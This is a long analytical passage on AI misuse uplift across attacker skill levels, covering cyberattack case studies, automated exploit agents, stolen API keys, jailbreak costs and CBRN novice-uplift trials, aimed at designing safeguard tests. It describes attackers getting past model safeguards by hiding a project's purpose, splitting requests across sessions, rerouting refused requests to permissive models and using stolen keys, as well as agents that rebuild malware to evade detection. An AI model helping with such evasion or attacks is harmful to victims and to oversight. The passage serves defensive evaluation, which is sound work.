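Part of the argument rests on Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts. They used a summary of what each user had done to match each activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK groups techniques under 14 tactics, or goals, such as getting into a network or stealing data. The 13,873 activities they recorded covered all 14 tactics.

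Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The traditional formula for cyber risk instead multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack fails if any of the three is missing.

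Adding the scores for threat, the model's contribution and potential impact reveals cases that multiplying them would hide. Suppose each score has an invented maximum of 33 points, and a curious beginner with no bad intentions gets a coding agent to produce a self-spreading exploit. The account scores 0 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 20 for potential impact. The sum is 50, but the product is zero, even though a developer would want to know about this account.

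Guru and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is. Its drawback is that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Someone who builds working malware and never uses it could score higher than someone who steals a company's customer records with a bought password. Higher scores therefore don't prove that attackers are getting into more networks.

### What the highest-scoring users did

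Most users wanted help preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, or going from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted a high score nearly as well. Several other techniques for working inside a compromised network were three to five times as common among the highest-risk users as in the whole group.

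The features investigators usually look at were much less informative. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (0.27), as did assessed skill with the rest of the score (0.28). Users of the chat interface, the coding agent and the programming interface had much the same risk profiles. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the overall ranking barely changed.

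The suspected state group behind the espionage campaign of November 2025 got the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users used a similar number, and several low-risk users used more. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another. According to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work, people stepped in at four to six decision points in each attempt, and the group breached a few of about 30 targets.

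The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the study, as requests shifted towards live operations. Searches for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The rise did not come from users asking for more kinds of help, because the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and so may the medium-risk cut-off. If many accounts were just below it, a modest change in behaviour could have produced much of the increase.

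The finding about lateral movement may be partly circular. Guru and colleagues say their scoring gives the highest risk weight to lateral movement and similar activities, so people who do these things will tend to get high scores. The result is still useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it would be stronger if the researchers had compared the activity with damage to victims.

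### Why skill may matter more than the correlation suggests

A correlation of 0.28 means assessed skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. But studying only banned accounts can make a correlation look weaker than it is. In the following invented example, 1,000 people misuse a model for hacking, and each is high or low on skill and high or low on the rest of the score. The dataset leaves out three-quarters of the people who are low on both, because they do too little for investigators to classify.

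| Skill and rest of score | All 1,000 people | People in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 400 | 100 |
| Low skill, high rest of score | 100 | 100 |
| High skill, low rest of score | 100 | 100 |
| Both high | 400 | 400 |
| Correlation | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The correlation falls by half although nobody's behaviour has changed. It would fall by the same amount if the dataset instead left out three-quarters of the skilled, high-scoring people because they knew how to avoid detection. If it left out three-quarters of both groups, the correlation would be zero. Nobody knows how strong these effects are in the real data, so the true correlation could be slightly or much higher than 0.28.

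Errors in rating skill would weaken the correlation further. Anthropic based the scores on its safety classifiers, threat intelligence and users' activity on its products. A beginner who pastes in someone else's code could look like an expert. The study also shows little of what people did without Claude. A skilled intruder who moves through a network by hand and asks Claude only to tidy up a script may get a low score but do serious damage.

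The correlation is good evidence that apparent skill is a poor way to choose which Claude accounts to investigate, but only weak evidence that skill no longer affects how much harm an attacker does.

### Four attackers and what they achieved

The case studies in Anthropic's September report are more direct evidence because they describe actual break-ins. Four of the case studies involve very different people.

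| Attacker | Who they were | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage operation | At least one Russian speaker; consistent with public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard | Targeted more than 20 organisations; stole mail from at least eight, a drone maker's software and over 300,000 national identity records |
| Chinese-speaking group | Several people, probably in Changsha, of whom two were undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations; took student data from an education company and citizen records from a government agency |
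| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | Separate criminals with their own tools | Took over a terabyte from one technology provider; reached the data of about 200 organisations through one software company and thousands through another |
| Hacktivist | One French speaker with political aims | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets; took 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including political party records |

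These attackers differed far more in their resources than in their results. One hacktivist got into a third of the targets that Anthropic tracked and built a search site where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement. That would once have taken several programmers. The ShinyHunters affiliates often didn't understand the systems they had entered. They gave the AI a general goal and left it to work out the details.

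But none of the four attackers was clearly a beginner. One of the undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Their group also found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The hacktivist built a custom scanning tool and exploited an undocumented flaw, though it is unclear how much of this was possible without AI. The ShinyHunters collective was already known for large thefts. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, so we can't tell from them how many less skilled people tried the same thing and failed.

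Skill still affected how well the attackers protected themselves. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed their own server address and several access codes. The Russian operation had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and rebuild it if they were. Detection used to force such groups to spend time and money on new tools. For this attacker, the main uplift was probably faster recovery from detection, which a test of whether novices can write malware wouldn't measure.

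People also made the most important decisions themselves. They chose targets, reviewed what they had stolen and decided how to make money from it. Anthropic notes that in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step, so the degree of automation is not a good measure of harm.

Automation does make attacks faster. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen access code to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If a developer takes 24 hours to review and ban a flagged account, an attacker working at that pace could finish eight such break-ins first. A developer may have months to notice planned violence but only hours to stop a cyberattack, so tests of cyberattack safeguards should record how many minutes pass before the safeguards stop an attack.

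### Attackers who steal access to AI

Several of these attackers used other people's accounts. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner pays for the computing, and the activity appears to come from a legitimate business.

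Another Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen approaches failed. A separate group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their login details to sell to other resellers.

Stolen API keys weaken safeguards that depend on knowing the customer. Identity checks don't help when a thief is using a legitimate customer's key, and a ban cuts off the victim while the thief moves on to another key. Refusals and filters still work because they apply to a request regardless of who sends it. A test in which the attacker opens a new account may therefore overstate how well monitoring works. Testers could instead take over a consenting customer's account that has a long history of harmless use and measure how quickly the developer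 notices the change.

### Google's reports of September and November 2026

Google sees a different set of attackers through its model Gemini and its incident response business, Mandiant. Its reports support the view that AI makes existing methods faster. In one case, the criminal group TeamPCP used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. CyberInsider adds that the campaign obtained thousands of credentials, and that Google's researchers thought it used known techniques with new speed and independence.

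State groups often used AI for simple work. An Iranian group had Gemini find email addresses and translate text, and a Chinese group used it to profile targets and draft messages. A highly skilled attacker may therefore send requests that look like a beginner's or an office worker's. A tester who assumes that dangerous people ask advanced questions would miss these requests.

As of September, Google had not seen anyone use a fully automated system to find unknown flaws and exploit them against real targets. One espionage group linked to China had tried, without success, to build an agent that could choose its own next steps. Two months later, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. The system, which Google named "exploit_agent", compares widely used software before and after a security update, identifies what the update fixed, then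 writes an exploit and uses it (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Data on the attackers' server suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

The change between the two reports is slightly smaller than it seems. In September, Google was referring to zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Otto describes exploit_agent as starting from flaws that the maker has just fixed, which are easier to find because the fix reveals them. Attackers can still use these flaws because many organisations take months to install updates.

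It is also unclear how much skill this attack required. Somebody had to build the system, but its code included instructions for a user, so whoever ran it may not have built it. Google expects such systems to spread because they are easy to start using. Its analysts have already seen attackers use free, publicly available frameworks against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia. As with a shared jailbreak, one expert's work can give many less skilled people most of that expert's ability.

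But an exploit written by AI may not work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language common on websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them. People who could recognise and repair a faulty exploit still had an advantage over those who could only ask for one. The automated tools also left obvious traces, so a well-staffed security team may catch them more easily than a careful human intruder.

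Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026. AI probably contributed, because Larsen's *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* reports that Google had identified a criminal using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. But one high month is limited evidence, and VulnCheck's figures show attackers still exploit only a small share of published flaws.

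### What low-skill criminals do with AI

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre looked for evidence among criminals themselves. They collected 97,895 threads that mentioned AI on underground forums between November 2022 and December 2025. They read about 3,200 closely, and one of the three researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions.

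Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI had turned beginners into capable hackers. Forum members who already knew how to program saved time with AI, much as other programmers do. Beginners often couldn't tell which part of the code was broken or what to ask for next. It was also easier for them to use the forums' ready-made scripts, which worked without AI. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability.

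Safeguards seemed to hinder these forum members. By late 2024, they were complaining that jailbreaks for the main chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Some switched to jailbreaks for open-weight models, which keep working, but those models were slower and less capable. Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT attracted much attention but few reports of success. The developers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

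The study can miss people who succeed, because someone with a profitable method has good reason not to post it. Hughes and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern. Sellers on these forums want to advertise, and anyone who could prove that AI had made them a better hacker would gain status. Forum members also discussed their results much more openly in areas where AI did help, such as running fake accounts and some romance scams. The study focuses on the everyday criminal underground, not on states or serious organised crime.

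Agents improved rapidly in 2026, so findings from 2025 could easily be out of date. Hughes and colleagues therefore added threads up to July 2026. They concluded that AI use had become widespread but was effective only for people who were already skilled.

This is compatible with Anthropic's cases if attackers now need less skill but still need some. For example, a campaign that used to require five specialists might now require one competent programmer who can set up an agent and notice when it goes wrong. That change matters a great deal to the programmer and the victims, but it makes no difference to a teenager who can't do either of those things, at least until somebody packages the whole system into a product.

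In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast how much AI would help different types of attacker. It expected the least skilled attackers to gain the most in social engineering (deceiving people into giving access), though from a low base. It expected highly capable states to be best placed to use AI in advanced operations. For lateral movement (spreading through a network after breaking in), it predicted minimal benefit for skilled attackers and none for the least skilled.

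That last prediction was roughly right at first, since only 6.5% of the accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude for lateral movement, but it looks less reliable now. In 2025 the NCSC also judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Google reported the automated attack six weeks before 2027, although breaking into websites through recently fixed flaws may not count as advanced.

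### Estimates of uplift for each step of an attack

Records of attacks can't show what would have happened without AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate this difference. They modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states, and calculated the expected damage per year as:

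number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, if 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 20%, the expected damage rises to about $20.7 million. A test that measured only the success rate would show only a 20% increase in expected damage.

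An attacker has to complete every necessary step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each one. If an attack has three steps with chances of 90%, 90% and 20%, it succeeds about 16% of the time. Raising one of the easy steps to 100% increases this to only 18%, while doubling the hardest step to 40% increases it to 32%. AI is therefore most useful to an attacker at their weakest step, which differs between novices and experts.

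Murray and colleagues' models suggest that AI adds most to the chance of success in five kinds of step:

- getting into the network
- running malicious code there
- gaining higher permissions
- moving to other computers
- causing the final damage, such as encrypting files

The pattern varied widely between scenarios. Getting into the network was one of the most important steps in several of them, but in others AI appeared to make that step slightly less likely to succeed.

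Human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. For the other scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 imitate five experts, and one human expert checked the answers. They also tested the model on the ransomware scenario, where its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger increase in total damage than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

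In the models, the AI of October 2025 raised estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. Estimated risk fell slightly in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by leading states, partly because of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Outside phishing, AI didn't consistently favor weaker or stronger attackers. These results are consistent with Anthropic's view that skill alone doesn't determine uplift, but most of the numbers came from a language model, and Murray and colleagues advise against using them for decisions.

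The figures are also old for this field. The best system considered could complete only an eighth of the tasks in one of the two benchmarks. The figures assume that attackers had full use of the AI's capabilities, through either jailbreaks or modified open-weight models. They therefore apply to an attacker who has already got past the safeguards, and a developer would need to combine them with the chance of getting that far.

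### The UK institute's hardest network

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a test of what such an attacker could do. Both OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and both models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

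In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. Eight months later, a model could break into a hardened one, and someone with $1,000, the top of the lowest money level in Zhang's scheme, could pay for five runs at the median cost.

Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- The institute had turned off the models' safeguards. An ordinary customer would have to get past them and keep them from interrupting a long task.
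- Nobody was defending the network. A security team might have noticed the intrusion and shut it down, especially if the models were as conspicuous as the tools Google observed.
- A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result may understate how hard it is to get in from outside.

The result therefore measures capability, not the strength of safeguards. It also suggests that getting past the safeguards can be an attacker's main expense. Suppose a jailbreak that works throughout such an attack takes a specialist 40 hours at $100 an hour, or $4,000. That is nearly 24 times the median cost of a run. If the attacker uses the same jailbreak on 100 networks, it adds only $40 to each attack, for a total of about $208 per network. As in the earlier example of the jailbreak seller, the developer gains more by finding and blocking a jailbreak quickly than by making it somewhat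 harder to discover.

If an attacker without technical skill could get the same model without safeguards, Anthropic's claim would be much closer to the truth. The model did the research itself, so the attacker would mainly need to choose a target and pay. For the most capable models, a tester should therefore put less weight on the attacker's knowledge of networks and more on whether they can get past the safeguards, steal access or find an equally capable open-weight model.

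### Which attacker to assume for each cyber harm

The cyber attackers in the company policies described earlier range from low-skilled individuals to well-resourced states. The cases of 2026 suggest that many serious harms come from people in between, who can program, keep trying for days or weeks, and use AI agents in place of colleagues. Amazon's moderately skilled attacker and Magic's talented undergraduate fit this description better than a beginner or a state agency does.

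| Harm | Attacker to assume | What the test should include |
|---|---|---|
| Simple malware and theft of personal accounts | A beginner with less than $1,000 and a few evenings | Plain requests, published jailbreaks and a comparison with ready-made scripts |
| Mass theft of data from poorly defended organisations | One to four people who can program, with public agent software and stolen API keys | Complete attacks on test networks, counting victims per day and time until detection |
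| Extortion of large companies | An experienced criminal group with several weeks and up to $1 million | Skilled jailbreakers, several models and a network with active defenders |
| Theft and publication of political data | One determined person who cares about a particular target | Repeated attempts over a month, including new accounts after each ban |
| Espionage | A state team with expert staff and many months | Whether AI speeds up the team's work and its recovery from detection |
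| Sabotage of infrastructure | A state team or a highly capable criminal group that knows industrial systems | Expert adaptive tests on realistic equipment with active defenders |

The evidence is strongest for mass data theft, where Anthropic and Google independently describe small groups using AI agents to move quickly. It is weakest for sabotage. Murray and colleagues assigned their infrastructure scenarios to attackers with the capacity of leading cyber institutions, because hobbyists generally can't attack such targets. That seems reasonable for a large power station. But the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, so a tester shouldn't assume that only states can reach physical equipment.

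A list of single harmful questions is a poor test for everything except the beginner's simple malware, because attackers give agents long tasks, and many of the steps are ones that security staff also carry out legally. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now blocks activities such as ransomware development and mass data theft in real time on its most capable models, and uses a programme that checks users' identities for riskier work that defenders also do. Testers should try to pass that check with a false identity and also try to jailbreak the model. They should then run the same tasks in the role of genuine defenders and count how often the safeguards stop them, since a filter that blocks every request to examine a network would leave the victims of these attacks with less help than before.

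## Biological, chemical and conventional weapons

An AI agent can now run some cyberattacks from start to finish, but a weapon also needs materials, equipment and physical work. Someone who wants to spread a disease has to obtain a pathogen, grow it and release it without getting caught. AI can answer questions about these steps, but a person still has to carry out most of them.

People who assess this risk consider two kinds of attacker. In the novice threat model, AI lets someone with little training do what used to take years of study. In the expert threat model, it speeds up people who already have the training and a laboratory. Novices are far more numerous but start much further from a weapon. A company that tests its model only with novices could miss the danger if the model mainly helps experts.

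### Who has attempted such attacks

The two best-known cases involved trained people. The cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists for its programme to make sarin, a nerve agent. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. Its attempts to use biological agents caused no known deaths.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a microbiologist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them, though he died before any trial. Scientists who took part in a Swiss project described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* considered the letters the only large-scale misuse of research up to that time. Unlike the cult, which had money and many members, the microbiologist worked alone, if the FBI was right, but he had expert knowledge and access to a government laboratory.

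Famous cases leave out most of the people who tried and failed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives counts from a database of plots by non-state attackers. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Type of plot | Plots with apparent intent to release an agent | Agent used | 100 or more casualties |
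|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

Only 11 of these 518 plots caused 100 or more casualties, and all 11 were chemical. The counts don't include the plotters' training, so they can't show how much better experts did than novices. They also can't rule out a future disaster. Even if 3% of biological plots could cause 100 casualties, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing none among the 89 in the data. Nearly all of the plotters also had no useful AI.

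### Novices answering questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps untrained people with computer-based biology tasks relevant to weapons. Most of the researchers came from Scale AI, which evaluates AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They recruited 57 novices. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task, either with or without AI. Everyone could use the internet, and the hardest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

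Access to AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

Many of the questions were hard for experts too. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2% using the internet. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison may favor the novices.

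AI models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Many novices evidently failed to get the model's best answer, or got it and didn't trust it.

On one long virology task, participants with AI did no better than those without it, scoring 53.4% compared with 58.2%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so part of AI's usual advantage may come from finding the right source. However, a mistake in the instructions makes this result less reliable.

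Nearly 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The participants were answering test questions, which look much more innocent than a request for a weapon. They also used models from 2025, before Anthropic introduced the stricter filters on Fable 5.

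### Novices writing attack plans

Writing a plan is closer to carrying out an attack than answering test questions is. In a larger trial for Amazon, published in July 2026, Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Most had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. In all but the nuclear scenarios, the attacker worked alone and had $7,500.

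One group used only a search engine, and another used an unreleased AI model from the start. A third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model on a second day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically reliable and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans.

Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans were the least concerning. Amazon then added training and filters aimed at the radiological problem, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

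The experts also judged the model's instruction equal in quality to an expert's in 69% of the chemical plans they assessed and 19% of the biological ones, but neither kind of plan showed material uplift. Testing only the quality of the model's answers would have raised concern about all four types of weapon.

Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are the experts' predictions. The participants also had about six hours to write a first plan, whereas real plotters often take months. Someone who used the model every evening for months might get more help from it, or might find more reasons to give up.

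Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more training, arguing that they could already plan such attacks and would therefore inflate the measured effect of AI. But a controlled trial avoids this problem by putting equally skilled people in both groups. If experts score 70% without AI and 80% with it, only the ten-point difference counts as uplift. A better reason to exclude experts is that most company policies are about whether AI creates new attackers, but excluding them means the trial provides no evidence about the expert threat model.

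### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. One OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own fields, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The tests did not measure whether a beginner could use such a model to do the physical laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers' organisation, Active Site, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

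The participants attempted five tasks with safe substitutes for dangerous materials. Three tasks formed the core of a process for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and a list of goals, but no protocols. They had to choose their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI models had their safety classifiers turned off, so the trial measured what a novice could do after getting past that layer of safeguards.

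| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The small difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance, as could the difference in cell culture among all participants. Only the last comparison was statistically significant. People with AI still got slightly further on most tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

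So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had about a two-in-three chance of missing a doubling of the odds. The results are still evidence against a very large effect, since a standard calculation from the counts puts the upper limit of AI's benefit on those tasks at about seven percentage points.

Experts and experienced forecasters had expected many more participants to finish, predicting on average that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would do so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a future trial would correspond to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected other obstacles to remain even if novices became competent in the laboratory.

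### Why knowledge and practical success differ

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the Scale AI and Active Site trials, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Both trials used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models are unlikely to explain the difference.

Laboratory work depends partly on observation and manual skill. A beginner who has read that a sample must stay clean may still contaminate it without noticing. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows the movements. But practical skill was sometimes less of an obstacle than experts had expected. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which scientists usually learn from a mentor.

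Beginners also have trouble recognising a wrong answer. The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and supplies for one of the core tasks. People with access to AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. A trained biologist might have spotted the errors and asked a better question.

Some participants may not have used AI well. Two in five never uploaded an image, even though a photo can help a model identify what went wrong. However, the people who used AI most did no better at cell culture.

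The models in both trials are now well over a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Better automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. The results are a reasonable estimate of how much mid-2025 chatbots helped beginners, but developers shouldn't use them to conclude that December 2026 models are safe.

### Anthropic's five biological cases

There is much less controlled evidence about experts. Gupta and colleagues list two earlier trials with a substantial number of experts, both from 2024, by OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither found statistically significant uplift. OpenAI has since worked with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio to have GPT-5 improve a common laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments, and reports that the model introduced a new mechanism. This suggests AI can contribute ideas to a working laboratory, but the work did not measure how much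 AI would help people trying to make a weapon.

All five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved working scientists who used AI after bypassing the company's regional restrictions.

| Research | What Claude contributed | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a mosquito-borne virus, with work planned at a military institute | Later, editing of research documents and code for the platform that gave researchers access | Blocked the original grant application |
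| Bird flu in mammals | Study planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the work to weaker models |
| Pox viruses, at a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
| Animal venoms, mainly for new medicines | A catalogue of molecules and software to alter them | Left most of it alone |
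| Toxins, for a national research programme | Computational design and progress reports | Left most of it alone |

In the first case, the access platform served dozens of researchers, many of them virologists. After Claude refused some requests, the developer set up the platform to send such requests to more permissive models from other companies, so the researchers didn't need any jailbreaking skill.

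In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude had given mostly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. This is a partial success for the safeguards, but an attack success rate would not show it.

These cases do not show that anyone intended harm, made a weapon or planned an attack. The same work could lead to vaccines, painkillers or earlier warning of a pandemic. Some of the behaviour was secretive, such as a request in the toxin case to describe the substances only vaguely in progress reports, but scientists may also have commercial or political reasons for secrecy.

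Anthropic also had no comparison group, so it could only estimate how much AI changed the research. An hour is very fast for a complete grant application, but a laboratory still has to win the money and do the experiments. The cases don't show how common such work is either. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company publishes only notable cases, so novices may be trying even though none appear in these five.

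### Open malice and dual-use research

Anthropic's view is that openly malicious attackers are often less capable. This applies especially well to biology, where a skilled person can describe dangerous work as vaccine research. Some scientists may not know that their work serves a weapons programme. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

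This argument is a convincing criticism of safeguards that depend on what users say. In FAR.AI's test, for example, the leading models answered none of the requests that stated a harmful purpose but did answer some technical ones. But honest scientists give innocent explanations too, so the argument doesn't show that giving one is suspicious.

Suppose 10,000 virologists use a model and five of them secretly work on weapons. All 10,000 say they are doing medical research, so that claim doesn't help identify the five. Now suppose that four of the five and 500 of the others hide their location. Someone who hides their location is about 16 times as likely as the average user to be working on weapons, but the chance is still below 1%. Anthropic would need to know much more before it could treat such a person as an attacker.

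Anthropic changed its safeguards as its models improved. Tests indicated that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so the company concentrated on keeping novices from getting information about known biological weapons. Its filters therefore did not block most of the venom and toxin work.

The company says it can no longer be sure that current models are below that level. It therefore restricted a wide range of dual-use questions, whose answers could serve either medicine or weapons, on recent models such as Fable 5. This moved the safeguards from the novice threat model towards the expert one. It also meant that the safeguards affected many more legitimate scientists, as the refusals of rare-disease questions described earlier suggest.

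Anthropic concludes that the safest approach is to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting can consider a person's employer and past work, which a single question to a filter doesn't reveal. But if the FBI was right that an army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters, he would probably have passed vetting. Vetted users therefore still need monitoring.

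### Missile and drone builders

Anthropic also describes six operations in China, Russia and Yemen that used Claude for conventional weapons. In four of them, people who already had the hardware and expertise were developing the weapons or their control systems. These cases fit the expert threat model more clearly than the biological ones, because the military purpose was explicit in the work.

A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres and another set of missiles. The group used Claude instead of human software engineers to develop guidance software. Several copies of Claude worked at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code.

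Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group's members hid the purpose of the software and split the work across sessions. They test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had also built simulation tools that could run without Claude.

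The Russian group was probably a small team of freelancers with ties to a regional university. They used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real hardware. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, and eight of them did only ordinary freelance work. The team claimed to have state funding, but Anthropic could not verify this.

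Both groups used AI for engineering work. Someone without a rocket could have asked for the same software but would have had no use for it. The Yemeni group's failed test also shows that good software doesn't guarantee a working weapon, though it may let engineers find faults and try again sooner.

A realistic test would therefore use trained engineers who already have suitable equipment. They could spend several weeks, with and without AI, on a harmless control problem such as keeping a civilian drone steady in wind. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend such safe substitutes but warn that researchers must check whether the substitutes predict performance on the task of concern. Testers could separately try, over many sessions, to get the most suspicious parts of the project past the AI's safeguards.

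Some support work requires much less technical skill. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find foreign suppliers and write emails that hid the Russian military customers. Each request looked like ordinary office work, as many of the scam networks' requests did.

### How a few experts can dominate the risk

Experts can account for much of the expected harm even though they are rare, because an attack requires many steps and experts are more likely to complete all of them. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one while an expert has a 90% chance. The novice would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts and the expert about once in three. If 100 novices and one expert each made one attempt, the expert would account for 78% of the expected successes.

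If AI reduces the ten steps to three, the 100 novices now account for 94% of the expected successes. *Who Should We Fear More*, which models biological risk similarly, finds that the likely perpetrator is someone with considerable means, even though weaker attackers are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weaker attackers can quickly become the more likely source of a successful attack.

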